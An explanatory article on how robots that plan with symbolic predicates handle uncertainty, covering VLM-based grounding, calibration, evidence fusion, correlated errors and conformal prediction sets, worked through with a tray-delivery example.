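# Uncertainty-aware symbolic reasoning in robots: neuro-symbolic world models, confidence estimation and conformal prediction

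## What does a robot assume when it plans with symbols?

Many robots decide what to do by reasoning over symbols. Software turns camera images and position estimates into predicates, which are statements about objects that are either true or false, such as "the shelf is clear". A planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the predicates that are true now to the ones that should be true at the end. A symbolic world model consists of these predicates and the rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. A system is neuro-symbolic if it combines neural networks, usually for perception, with explicit symbols and rules.

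People can read a symbolic plan, and a program can check each step against the rules. But the planner's input is a set of statements that are either true or false, which can't express uncertainty about the world. Something may block the camera, the position estimate may be off by a hand's width, or a person may step in the way. Uncertainty-aware methods track how doubtful each statement is and account for that doubt when planning.

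In robotics, "world model" can also mean a neural network that predicts future observations from a learned internal code. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, point out that such codes don't map directly to meaningful physical quantities. In a symbolic world model, a person can state what every element means.

In a small delivery task, for example, a mobile robot carries a tray and must set it down inside a marked bay beside a walkway. Three predicates describe the situation: in(robot,bay) is true when the robot is within the bay's markings, clear(bay) when the bay contains no people and no objects other than the robot, and holding(tray) when the tray is in the gripper. The goal is in(tray,bay). People use the walkway, so a tray left across the bay's line is a trip hazard.

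### Predicates, states and actions

The usual way of writing such a model comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a program for a robot that navigates and rearranges objects. The planner represents each action as an operator with a name, preconditions that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, given as a list of statements to add and a list to delete. It assumes that anything not listed in the effects stays the same. This convention was a response to the frame problem, which Cordell Green's earlier system handled with special axioms stating, for example, that a box stays put when the robot drives somewhere else.

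Most planners today read these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, extended it to time and numbers and describe its core as a standard syntax for STRIPS. A domain file holds the predicates and actions, and a separate problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The action that matters most for the tray could read:

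```
(:action set-down
  :parameters (?t - tray ?b - bay)
  :precondition (and (holding ?t) (in robot ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (in ?t ?b) (not (holding ?t)) (not (clear ?b))))
```

A second action, enter, requires the bay to be clear and the robot to be outside it. Its effect is to add in(robot,bay). A symbolic state assigns true or false to every predicate the planner uses, so the whole plan fits in a small table.

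| Predicate | Start | After enter | After set-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| in(robot,bay) | true after entry only: false | true | true |
| clear(bay) | true | true | false |
| holding(tray) | true | true | false |
| in(tray,bay) | false | false | true |

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) writes the same step as arithmetic on vectors of zeros and ones. If **x** is the current state, the next state is **add** ∨ (**x** ∧ ¬**del**), which sets every predicate the action deletes to 0 and then every predicate it adds to 1. With the predicates in the table's order, the state before set-down is (1,1,1,0), the delete vector is (0,1,1,0) and the add vector is (0,0,0,1). Deleting leaves (1,0,0,0), and adding gives (1,0,0,1), the table's last column. Four predicates allow 2⁴ = 16 states, and thirty allow more than a billion, which is one reason planners tend to start from a single state.

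### From a camera image to one state

Classical planning assumes the initial state is known, but a robot has to work it out from sensor data. Deciding which predicates hold based on that data is called grounding. A common tool is a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that answers text questions about images. The software turns each predicate into a question ("Is the bay clear?"), sends it to the VLM with the current image, and writes the answer into the initial state. A classical planner such as Fast Downward then searches for a plan.

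The VLM's "Yes" has a probability attached. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, describe the common robotics pipeline as accepting the text answer and planning as if it were true. This is hard grounding, in which the pipeline keeps the most likely value of each predicate and discards its probability. A "Yes" at 60% therefore produces the same symbol as a "Yes" at 95%. A conformal method could instead return a prediction set, the answers it does not rule out, and at 60% that set might contain both "Yes" and "No".

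The pipeline makes the strong assumption that the world is closed. Fox and Long note that a PDDL problem must list every proposition that holds at the start, and the planner treats any proposition missing from the list as false. If no detector reports a crate in the bay, the planner plans as if there were none. The pipeline also assumes that a single state is the true one. For the tray, the planner receives (0,1,1,0) and no information about the other fifteen possible states. Some planners can instead work from a belief set, a set of states that are all considered possible.

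The remaining assumption is that each action has the effects listed in the model. Nilsson and Fikes told their readers to keep an operator distinct from the routine that moves the robot. In the model, set-down always puts the tray in the bay, but the real arm controller may drop it.

### Letting the VLM plan, or only look

A VLM can also propose actions directly, without symbols. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares the two uses. Its "VLM-as-planner" receives the image, the goal and the available actions, and chooses what to do. Its "VLM-as-grounder" only answers yes-no questions about predicates, and Fast Downward does the planning. The grounder also checks preconditions before each action and effects after it. If a check fails, the system grounds every predicate again and replans.

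The comparison covered 150 simulated tasks and five open models, chosen from 21. In a world of coloured blocks, the grounders solved 46% of tasks and the planners 9%. In household tasks, the grounders solved 5% and the planners 34%. When Merler and colleagues gave one of the planning models blank images, its household success rate stayed at 24%, so the planners' lead in these tasks apparently came mostly from general knowledge of household chores rather than better sight.

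The grounders failed in the household because an episode can require up to 120 predicate predictions, and a single wrong value can corrupt the state. If every prediction were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, all 120 would be right in only about 30% of episodes. Actual accuracy was lower. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, correctly judged whether the robot was holding an object in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on task difficulty, but whether an object was within reach in only 42% to 63%. These models are about a year old or older, so these accuracy figures are dated, but errors compound for any grounder that has to make so many predictions.

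The headline figures don't settle which of the two approaches is better. Merler and colleagues gave both approaches information from the simulator about objects out of view. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) tested both without this information on household tasks, using GPT-4.1. The grounder now solved more of the simple tasks (40% against the planner's 20%) and the medium ones (21% against 7%), but it solved none of the hard tasks, while the planner solved a third.

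### Where the predicates come from

An engineer can write three predicates for a tray by hand, but this becomes impractical for a robot that meets new equipment every month. In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the robot's software invents the predicates itself, as short Python programs that can call a VLM. The predicate for holding a block first reads the gripper's finger position. If the gripper is open, the program returns false without using an image. Otherwise, it crops the picture to the block and the robot and asks the VLM whether the robot is holding the block. Predicates that use sensor data in this way are called "primitive", while "derived" predicates are computed from other predicates, such as whether a block rests on a plate either directly or on top of other blocks.

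The robot learns predicates in a loop. It plans with the predicates it has, tries the plans, and records which skills succeeded or failed. Given examples of both, a VLM proposes code for predicates that might distinguish successes from failures or describe what changed after a successful action. The software then searches for a small set of predicates whose action rules best classify the recorded successes and failures. If a tray robot kept failing to set trays down in occupied bays, something like clear(bay) should become a precondition.

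In five simulated domains, the method solved almost every test task, including tasks with more objects than it had trained on, and roughly matched expert-designed predicates. Liang and colleagues left real robots and partly hidden scenes to future work. They also assumed that the robot can tell whether a skill succeeded, and the method needs to learn from failures, which do no damage in a simulator.

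Learned rules can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Ajith and Chamzas learn predicates and operators from before-and-after images alone. If an action never appears in their data for some state, they provisionally treat it as impossible there. They acknowledge that it may just not have been tried, so their method allows exceptions at a penalty.

### What can be uncertain

"The robot is uncertain about the bay" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

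Sensor noise is the mildest source of uncertainty. Glare or poor light makes the answer to "Is the bay clear?" vary from one image to the next, and taking more images helps as long as their errors are not all the same. But if a side panel hides a crate, more images from the same spot don't help, and the robot has to move. Azran and colleagues give the example of a bowl inside a closed cabinet. With hard grounding, the robot repeatedly plans to drive to a bowl it cannot see. They also warn against trusting a VLM's probabilities for hidden objects, because its training questions are mostly about things in the picture. They allow a third answer for "not enough evidence". *PDDL-ART* (2026) tests whether a VLM can recognise that vision cannot settle a predicate and call another tool instead.

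Model ignorance means that the symbols or rules are incomplete. If the bay floor slopes and trays slide off it, but no predicate represents the slope, perfect vision would not help. Nobody can list every condition that a real action depends on, which is known as the qualification problem. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose the missing facts, such as where an object might be or what a button does, and treat most of them as unknown until the robot has checked. They treat both hidden objects and unknown action effects as gaps in the model. In the tray example, it is useful to distinguish the two, because looking behind the panel reveals the crate but not the missing rule about slopes.

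The outcome of an action can be uncertain even when the robot knows the state exactly. For example, a tray may tip when the gripper opens. Azran and colleagues represent this uncertainty by pairing the deterministic STRIPS model with a skill executor that returns a random result.

The robot also has to forecast whether a symbol will still be true when it acts. The bay may be clear when the robot looks and occupied ten seconds later when the tray comes down. Under the STRIPS convention, clear(bay) stays true until one of the robot's own actions deletes it, even if a pedestrian steps into the bay. *ExoPredicator* (2025) learns abstract models for such changing worlds, but it simplifies the perception problem to do so.

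### A correct plan from the wrong state

Suppose a low crate sits in the back corner of the bay, half behind the panel. The VLM gives "Yes, the bay is clear" a probability of 60%, so hard grounding records clear(bay) as true. The planner returns enter, then set-down. This plan is correct for the recorded state, because every precondition holds and the actions achieve the goal. But clear(bay) is actually false, so enter is not permitted. When the robot carries out the plan, it lowers the tray onto the edge of the crate, and the tray's contents slide into the walkway.

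Azran and Keren describe a similar case, in which a kitchen robot's VLM rates the top shelf as clear with 60% confidence and the bottom shelf with 95%. After rounding, both shelves count as clear. The robot may then put the milk on the top shelf, hit a hidden object and knock a glass jar to the floor, even though the original confidence scores favoured the bottom shelf.

The standard defence is to replan when something goes wrong, but this often fails in ViPlan, even though mistakes there are easy to recover from. The simulator rejects any action whose preconditions are false, nothing moves, and the system gets another try. However, a VLM that has wrongly labelled a precondition as true tends to do so again, and the robot repeats the same illegal action. Reminding the VLM of the earlier failure made little difference.

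Outside the simulator, nothing rejects the action. Replanning also needs a signal that something went wrong, and there may be none. If the position estimate wrongly places the robot inside the bay, the robot sets the tray down across the line, and a check that uses the same estimate will confirm in(tray,bay). Xiao and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for cases where a plan continues despite wrong predictions. Azran and colleagues write that replanning is a poor strategy when it is difficult or impossible, for instance when the robot depends on a remote computer over a bad connection.

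Replanning comes too late when the failure itself does the damage. If the 60% estimate is accurate, four in ten such placements will meet an obstacle on the first attempt, however good the second plan is. The robot might lower that rate by driving round the panel for a second look or choosing another bay.

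## How do sensing and localisation errors become wrong symbols?

A robot's sensors produce numbers, such as the distance to a painted line or a score for the answer "Yes". Grounding turns each number into a predicate by comparing it with a cut-off, so a small error in the number can flip the predicate from false to true. The chance of a flip depends on how close the number is to the cut-off and how large its errors usually are.

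### From a position estimate to a probability

Suppose the localisation software, which works out the robot's position from its sensors and a map, puts the robot's rear edge 8 cm inside the bay's front line. The software also reports a standard deviation of 5 cm, the typical size of its error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the rear edge is really outside only when the estimate is at least 8/5 = 1.6 standard deviations too far forward. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre,

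P(in(robot,bay)) = Φ(distance inside ÷ standard deviation) = Φ(1.6) ≈ 0.945.

With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the result is Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79. Hard grounding records "true" in both cases, although the chance of error rises from about one in eighteen to more than one in five.

The 5 cm may combine several errors. If the errors in the robot's position on the map and the line's position are independent, with standard deviations of 4 cm and 3 cm, the distance between the two has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 cm. *Estimating Uncertain Spatial Relationships in Robotics* (2013), the online edition of a paper from the 1980s, gives the general theory for networks of such relationships. Software can use it to calculate, before the robot moves, whether accumulated errors are likely to make a planned sequence of actions fail. The theory tracks only averages and variances. In simulations where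 the angular errors had a standard deviation of up to 5°, its estimates of both stayed within 1% of the correct values.

The formula also needs the right standard deviation. If the wheels slip and the true standard deviation is 10 cm while the software reports 5 cm, the robot acts on a probability of 0.945 when the correct value is 0.79. A constant offset is worse. If someone repainted the line 10 cm further in and nobody updated the map, the robot's rear edge is probably about 2 cm outside the bay. Better position measurements might shrink the reported standard deviation to 2 cm, which would raise the calculated probability to Φ(4), or more than 0.9999, even though the predicate is probably false.

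A bell curve is the wrong shape when very different positions fit the data, for example when a robot can't tell two identical bays apart. The software can instead keep a list of weighted candidate positions and add up the weights of those where the predicate holds. If candidates with 70% of the weight lie inside the right bay, the probability that the robot is in that bay is 0.70. *Robotic Task Success Evaluation Under Multi-modal Non-Parametric Object Pose Uncertainty* (2024) does something similar for objects, using a distribution with several peaks to calculate how likely each possible error in the chosen estimate is. It ignores errors below a probability threshold, which saves computing time, but a rare error may still cause damage.

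Some pose estimators produce such distributions directly. The one in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) renders an image of the object for each candidate pose and compares it with the camera image pixel by pixel. Its distribution is wide for distant, small or hidden objects, and in any direction in which the object is symmetric. For instance, it can't determine how far a plain round tray has turned, because every angle produces the same image.

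Predicates such as near(robot,bay) have no exact boundary. *Efficient State Abstraction using Object-centered Predicates for Manipulation Planning* (2020) learns such predicates from positive and negative examples. The probability that a predicate holds depends on how common each kind of example is around the current configuration. A probability of 0.5 could come from a hundred mixed examples or from none, so a separate score measures how much to trust the probability, based on the number of similar examples.

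### From a VLM's answer to a probability

The probability of clear(bay) comes from a VLM. A VLM produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Azran and colleagues ask the VLM whether a predicate is true and read the probabilities of "true", "false" and "null". If these are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, the predicate's probability is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60. If "null" is the most likely of the three, they set the predicate's probability to 0.5 instead.

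Without "null", the answer for "not enough evidence", a VLM may give "true" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether a shelf behind a closed door is clear, because most shelves in its training pictures were clear. With "null" available, the robot can leave its earlier belief about the shelf unchanged. However, the rule can change the predicate's probability sharply after a small change in the VLM's output. With "true" at 0.48, "false" at 0.05 and "null" at 0.47, the predicate gets a probability of 0.91. If 0.01 moves from "true" to "null", "null" becomes the most likely answer and the probability drops to 0.5.

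Developers can also ask a VLM to write down how confident it is, which is possible even when the model's provider hides the token probabilities. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether this written confidence depends on the model's own reasoning. It varied parts of the written reasoning and measured how far the distribution of confidence scores moved. For the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the score for visual confidence barely moved in 64% to 73% of cases. In a version trained further to make its confidence more accurate, that share was 70% to 79%. A written "9 out of 10" is therefore a poor guide to whether the model found good evidence in the image.

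### Measuring and repairing calibration

The probability assigned to a statement is useful for planning only if it matches how often the statement is true. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies this standard to models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. Such a model should succeed in 80% of the trials where its confidence is 80%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Suppose a VLM answers 200 questions about bays:

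| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. If nine bays in ten are clear, a program that always outputs a 0.9 probability of "clear" has an ECE of zero, but it gives clear and blocked bays the same score. Evaluators therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

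An average can also hide a larger error on one type of question. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) put 13,077 yes-no questions to Qwen3-VL-8B about common ground between two people with different maps. When the model had both maps, its ECE was 0.174 overall, 0.094 where the right answer was "yes" and 0.403 where it was "no". With only one of the maps, its average confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93, and its ECE on the "no" questions rose to about 0.5. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error after such a split, because the evaluator sorts the questions by an answer that the model doesn't have. The imbalance still matters for a robot, because a wrong "yes" to "Is the bay clear?" can cause a collision, while a wrong "no" usually leads to a detour.

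The usual repair is Platt scaling, which fits a curve to labelled examples that the developers have set aside. It first converts the probability p into log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). These are zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The corrected log-odds are

a × logit(p) + b,

where a and b are the values that best predict the labels. An a below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle, and a negative b lowers all of them. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, a raw 0.95 becomes 0.76. The 0.60 for the bay with the hidden crate becomes 0.48, so even hard grounding would now record clear(bay) as false.

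As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order. If a VLM gives 0.60 both to an empty bay and to one with a hidden crate, no choice of a and b can separate them. The developers must also decide how many predicates share one curve. Azran and Keren fit a single curve per test domain in most of their comparisons between VLMs. A shared curve needs few labels, but it can be right on average while leaving one predicate overconfident and another underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes separate corrections for the different dimensions of a robot's action. By the same logic, each predicate could have its own curve, but this would require more labelled images.

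### When the VLM reveals no probabilities

Many of the strongest VLMs return only text, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, estimate the uncertainty from outside the model. The VLM must find the objects that a phrase such as "all medical objects" refers to, in effect answering yes or no for each object in the image. Their software then looks up how often the VLM was right in similar cases with known answers.

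Similarity has three parts: the wording of the request, the match between words and image, and the look of the scene. The software gives each labelled case a weight for each part and multiplies the three weights, so a case counts fully only if it is close in every respect. Suppose the similar cases add up to 20 after weighting. Eight were real targets, and the VLM said yes to seven of them. Twelve were not targets, and the VLM wrongly said yes to three. By Bayes' rule, a new "yes" is right with probability

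(8/20 × 7/8) / (8/20 × 7/8 + 12/20 × 3/12) = 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

The actual method adds small starting counts so that a handful of cases can't produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It also separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is high when there are many similar cases and the VLM often got them wrong, from epistemic uncertainty, which is high when there are few similar cases, suggesting that the request is unlike the calibration data. The last step corrects the probabilities with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, whereas Platt scaling fits one particular shape. Without this step, the estimates ranked the answers well but were numerically far off.

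On standard image sets, the method improved the ranking of answers much more than their accuracy. With the VLM Molmo on a set of robot scenes, the share of correctly located objects rose from 66.9% to 69.1%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores separate targets from other objects, rose from 44.4 to 66.6 out of 100. A simpler alternative runs the VLM on several slightly altered copies of the image and checks whether the answers agree. With five copies, it ranked answers better in all four comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report, but it needs five extra VLM runs per question. Combining the two methods worked best.

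The surrogate needs calibration cases that resemble the robot's surroundings. About 1,000 images were enough for useful estimates. When the labelled cases came from the robot scenes and the test images were everyday photographs, most of the gain for Molmo disappeared, but the results were not much worse than without the method.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, in ten scenes of seven objects each. It could ask questions and move obstacles before deciding. Three versions of their system failed on 10, 11 and 2 of the 70 objects. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, could also ask questions. It failed on 29 objects when it chose the actions itself and on 31 when it used the same perception software as the surrogate system, so better perception alone didn't help. Nearly all of these failures involved picking the wrong object.

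The gap is large, but the 70 trials provide less information than 70 separate tests would. Seven objects share each scene and instruction, so one misunderstanding can cause several failures, yet the significance test treats all 70 trials as independent. A person also answered the robot's questions reliably, which may not happen in a busy workplace. The experiments covered finding objects, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for predicates such as clear(bay), although these also have yes-or-no answers.

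### Combining several observations

A robot rarely has to rely on one image. Bayes' rule says how to combine two observations, o₁ and o₂, of a predicate f. If their errors are independent once the truth about f is fixed, then

odds(f | o₁, o₂) = odds(f) × [P(o₁ | f)/P(o₁ | not f)] × [P(o₂ | f)/P(o₂ | not f)].

The odds are the probability that f is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each bracket is a likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable the observation is if f is true. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a program can keep one running total per predicate. Azran and colleagues use the update

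new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(p),

where p is the VLM's probability for the latest image. A "null" answer gives p = 0.5, adds zero and leaves the belief alone. Two independent answers of 0.80 have odds of 4 each, so together they give 16 to 1, or 0.94.

This shortcut treats logit(p) as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is correct only if p assumes even prior odds. If bays are clear 90% of the time and p is calibrated on such bays, an uninformative image yields p = 0.9. Adding logit(0.9) for every frame counts this base rate repeatedly. Subtracting the log-odds of the base rate from each frame's logit(p) corrects the error. Zhang and colleagues include this correction when they update their estimates after a new instruction or reply from the user.

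*Symbolic State Estimation with Predicates for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (Migimatsu, Lian and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that uses a full probability model to combine evidence as a robot arm pushes pegs and plugs into holes. Small classifiers use camera images or measurements of force and motion to estimate predicates, such as whether the plug touches the surface. The program keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each symbolic state, such as "searching", "aligned" or "fallen". At each step, it predicts how the last action may have changed the state, then multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the new classifier outputs in that state.

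The program interprets each classifier's scores by learning from labelled data which scores that classifier usually produces in each state. Migimatsu and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose scores cluster around 0.4 when the predicate is true and spread over almost the whole range when it is false. A cut-off at 0.5 would turn a score of 0.4 into "false", although "true" is the more likely explanation.

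After training on 120 recorded runs of eight tasks, the system identified the state correctly 92% of the time, compared with 81% for a network that classified states directly, without predicates. On a task missing from the training data, the system scored 80% and the network 38%, which is good evidence that simple predicates carry over to new tasks better than whole states do. On the real robot, the system attempted 20 insertions with each of the three most error-prone connectors and completed 72% of them. Most failures came from slow searches or plugs that kept falling off, and few came from misidentifying the state.

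The camera and the force sensor worked well together because they fail for different reasons. Images can distinguish a fallen plug from one the robot is still moving around to find the hole, which force readings can't. When the plug lines up with the hole, its motion changes clearly but the images barely change. However, the program multiplies the evidence from all nine predicates as if it were independent, even though five of them come from the same wrist camera and a reflection on its lens could affect all five.

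### The same view, counted ten times

The update rule has a similar problem when a robot stands still, because it counts nearly identical frames as independent evidence. Suppose the robot looks at the bay with the half-hidden crate and the VLM gives "clear" a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5. Starting from even odds, the rule multiplies the odds from ten such frames to get 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, a probability of 0.98. A camera can take those ten frames in a second, while the robot learns almost nothing new.

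Suppose the side panel hides a crate in the bay in five cases out of eight. The VLM answers "clear" 90% of the time when no crate is visible and 10% of the time when one is. The probability of a single "clear" answer is then 0.9 if the bay is clear, and 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.6 if it contains a crate. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives the 0.60 above.

The panel doesn't move between frames, so a crate hidden behind it stays hidden. Ten "clear" answers in a row practically rule out a visible crate, but they are as likely with a hidden crate as with an empty bay. The correct ratio after ten frames is therefore 0.9¹⁰/(5/8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 3/8 × 0.1¹⁰) ≈ 1.6, and the probability is 0.615, which more frames from the same position can't raise. If the robot drives round the panel and gets one more "clear" from there, the ratio is multiplied by nine and the probability reaches 0.935.

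*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) describes the general mistake in the simple model, which assumes that views are independent given the object alone. The correct model assumes they are independent only given both the object and its surroundings, which here include the panel. Detector accuracy also depends on the sensor's position relative to the object, so nearby views tend to share errors.

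Azran and colleagues prove that repeated observations of an unchanging scene eventually make the robot's plan valid for the true state. Their proof requires that the VLM favours the right answer by at least a fixed margin whenever a predicate is visible, and that it answers "null" when the predicate is hidden. If the VLM instead answers "clear" at 0.60 while the crate is behind the panel, the guarantee no longer holds, and every new frame makes the belief worse.

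Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the old and new probabilities after the robot grasps or removes something, instead of multiplying the odds. Ten frames at 0.60 then give 0.60. But independent evidence no longer adds up either, so two separate sources at 0.80 give 0.80, where Bayes' rule would give 0.94.

### Errors that occur together

A planner needs all the predicates it relies on to be right at once. If each of ten predicates is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right could be anything from 50% to 95%, depending on how their errors overlap. In 100 situations, each predicate is wrong five times, which makes 50 errors in total. If the errors all fall in the same five situations, all ten predicates are right in the other 95. If no two errors coincide, all ten are right in only 50. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰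 ≈ 60%.

| Predicates, each 95% reliable | Errors never coincide | Errors independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

Calibrating each predicate separately can't narrow this range, because all three columns have the same accuracy per predicate. To narrow it, developers need labelled examples of whole states, or a model of what causes the errors.

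For localisation, the dependence between predicate errors can be modelled, because one error in the robot's position affects every predicate calculated from it. Suppose the tray's rear edge is estimated to come to rest 6 cm inside the front line, and the robot's rear edge 8 cm inside. If the position error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 cm, the probability of being inside is Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.885 for the tray and Φ(1.6) ≈ 0.945 for the robot. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives 0.836. But if the position error is the only error, the robot must be inside whenever the tray is, so the probability that both are inside is 0.885.

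The same error can also affect two predicates in opposite ways. If the bay is 16 cm longer than the robot and the robot believes it is in the middle, it has 8 cm to spare at each end. An error can put it over the front line or the back line, but not both. The chance that it is within both lines is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.89, the lowest possible for two predicates with these probabilities. At a standard deviation of 10 cm, the chance is 0.58, while multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.62.

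Software can preserve these links by drawing, say, 1,000 possible robot positions and working out all the position-based predicates for each one. The probability of a symbolic state is the share of draws that produce it. A later check that reuses the old position estimate adds no evidence, because it shares the same error.

Uncertainty about a robot's position can make the labels of different objects dependent on each other. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020), a study of maps with labelled objects, considers a classifier whose scores depend on the viewing angle. The viewing angles to two objects both depend on where the robot was standing, so a wrong position can distort the interpretation of both scores. This makes the two labels dependent even if the measurements themselves are independent.

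For VLM errors, there is usually no such model. Azran and Keren, like Azran and colleagues, multiply the predicates' probabilities and then rule out impossible states, such as a carton standing on two shelves at once. This captures dependence that follows from the task, but not dependence caused by poor lighting. They tested the resulting probabilities by collecting the most likely states until their probabilities added up to a chosen total, then checking how often the true state was among them. For GPT-4.1 and totals between 0.90 and 0.99, that frequency differed from the total by up to 11 percentage points. Both dependence and remaining calibration errors contribute to the gap.

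To test the effect of dependence alone, Azran and Keren built an artificial disturbance that corrupts a group of predicates together, as bad lighting might. They gave the program the exact probability of each predicate, so only the assumption of independence was wrong. The stated total probability then differed from the true one by at most 4.4 percentage points on average. The sets of states grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size, so the main effect was extra work for the planner. But small shortfalls were common in simulated household scenes. When a disturbance that occurred 20% of the time hit the least certain predicates, only 27% of the sets had a true probability of at least the requested 90%. Azran and Keren chose the strength and frequency of these disturbances, and they did not measure how strongly the errors of real VLMs depend on one another.

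## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Azran and Keren's sets of likely states contain the true state with the chosen total probability only if the states' probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed from the late 1990s, works even if they aren't. It uses labelled examples to measure how far off a model usually is, then returns a prediction set that contains the true answer with a probability the developers choose, such as 90%, called the coverage. The guarantee holds for any model, but only on average over all cases, so a robot that acts only when the set contains a single answer can be wrong in much more than 10% of those cases.

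### From 19 examples to a prediction set

Roboticists mostly use split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration examples separate from the training data. Suppose developers want 90% coverage for clear(bay), so the permitted error rate α is 0.1. They photograph 19 bays that were not used to train the VLM, check by hand whether each is clear, and ask the VLM about every photo.

They also choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when an answer fits badly with the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability the VLM assigns to the answer. If the VLM assigns 0.95 to "clear" and 0.05 to "blocked", the correct answer has a score of 0.05 when the bay is clear and 0.95 when it is blocked.

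Suppose the 19 scores for the correct answers, in order, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.85. The threshold is the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where n is the number of examples and the brackets mean rounding up. Here, that is the ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18th smallest, or 0.62. For a new photo, the prediction set contains every answer with a score of at most 0.62, which means every answer that the VLM gives a probability of at least 0.38.

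The proof of the guarantee depends only on ranks. The new photo's correct answer has a score too, though nobody knows it yet. If nothing distinguishes the new photo from the 19 calibration photos, this score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The prediction set contains the correct answer whenever this score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. That happens if it takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20 = 90%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

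With eight examples, the formula gives the ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9th smallest score, which doesn't exist. Using the largest of the eight would give coverage of only 8/9, or about 89%. The method therefore sets the threshold to infinity, so every prediction set contains both answers. The smallest useful number of examples is (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 20 photos is equally probable. Photos of 20 bays drawn at random from the same site meet this condition. It fails if 19 of the images are frames from a video of one bay and the other is a photo of a different bay, because the frames resemble each other more than they resemble the photo. The guarantee can also fail if the lighting or layout changes after calibration.

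Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that coverage holds for any score function, but they call the choice of score the most important decision in practice. If a program scored each answer with a random number between 0 and 1, the threshold from a large calibration set would be about 0.9, and the correct answer's score would fall below it 90% of the time. But about 81% of the prediction sets would contain both "true" and "false".

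### One predicate, four possible sets

A true-or-false predicate has four possible prediction sets: {true}, {false}, both answers, or neither. With the threshold of 0.62, three of them can occur:

| VLM's probability of "clear" | Score for "true" | Score for "false" | Prediction set | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | {true} | Enter, if the remaining risk is acceptable |
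| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | {true, false} | Look again, or find a plan that works either way |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | {false} | Use another bay |

The middle row is the bay with the half-hidden crate, which hard grounding recorded as clear.

An empty set can't occur at this threshold, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5. With a more accurate VLM, the threshold might be 0.30. An answer would then need a probability of at least 0.70, and the bay at 0.60 would get an empty set. An empty set can't contain the correct answer, so it is always a miss, and the robot should not act on it.

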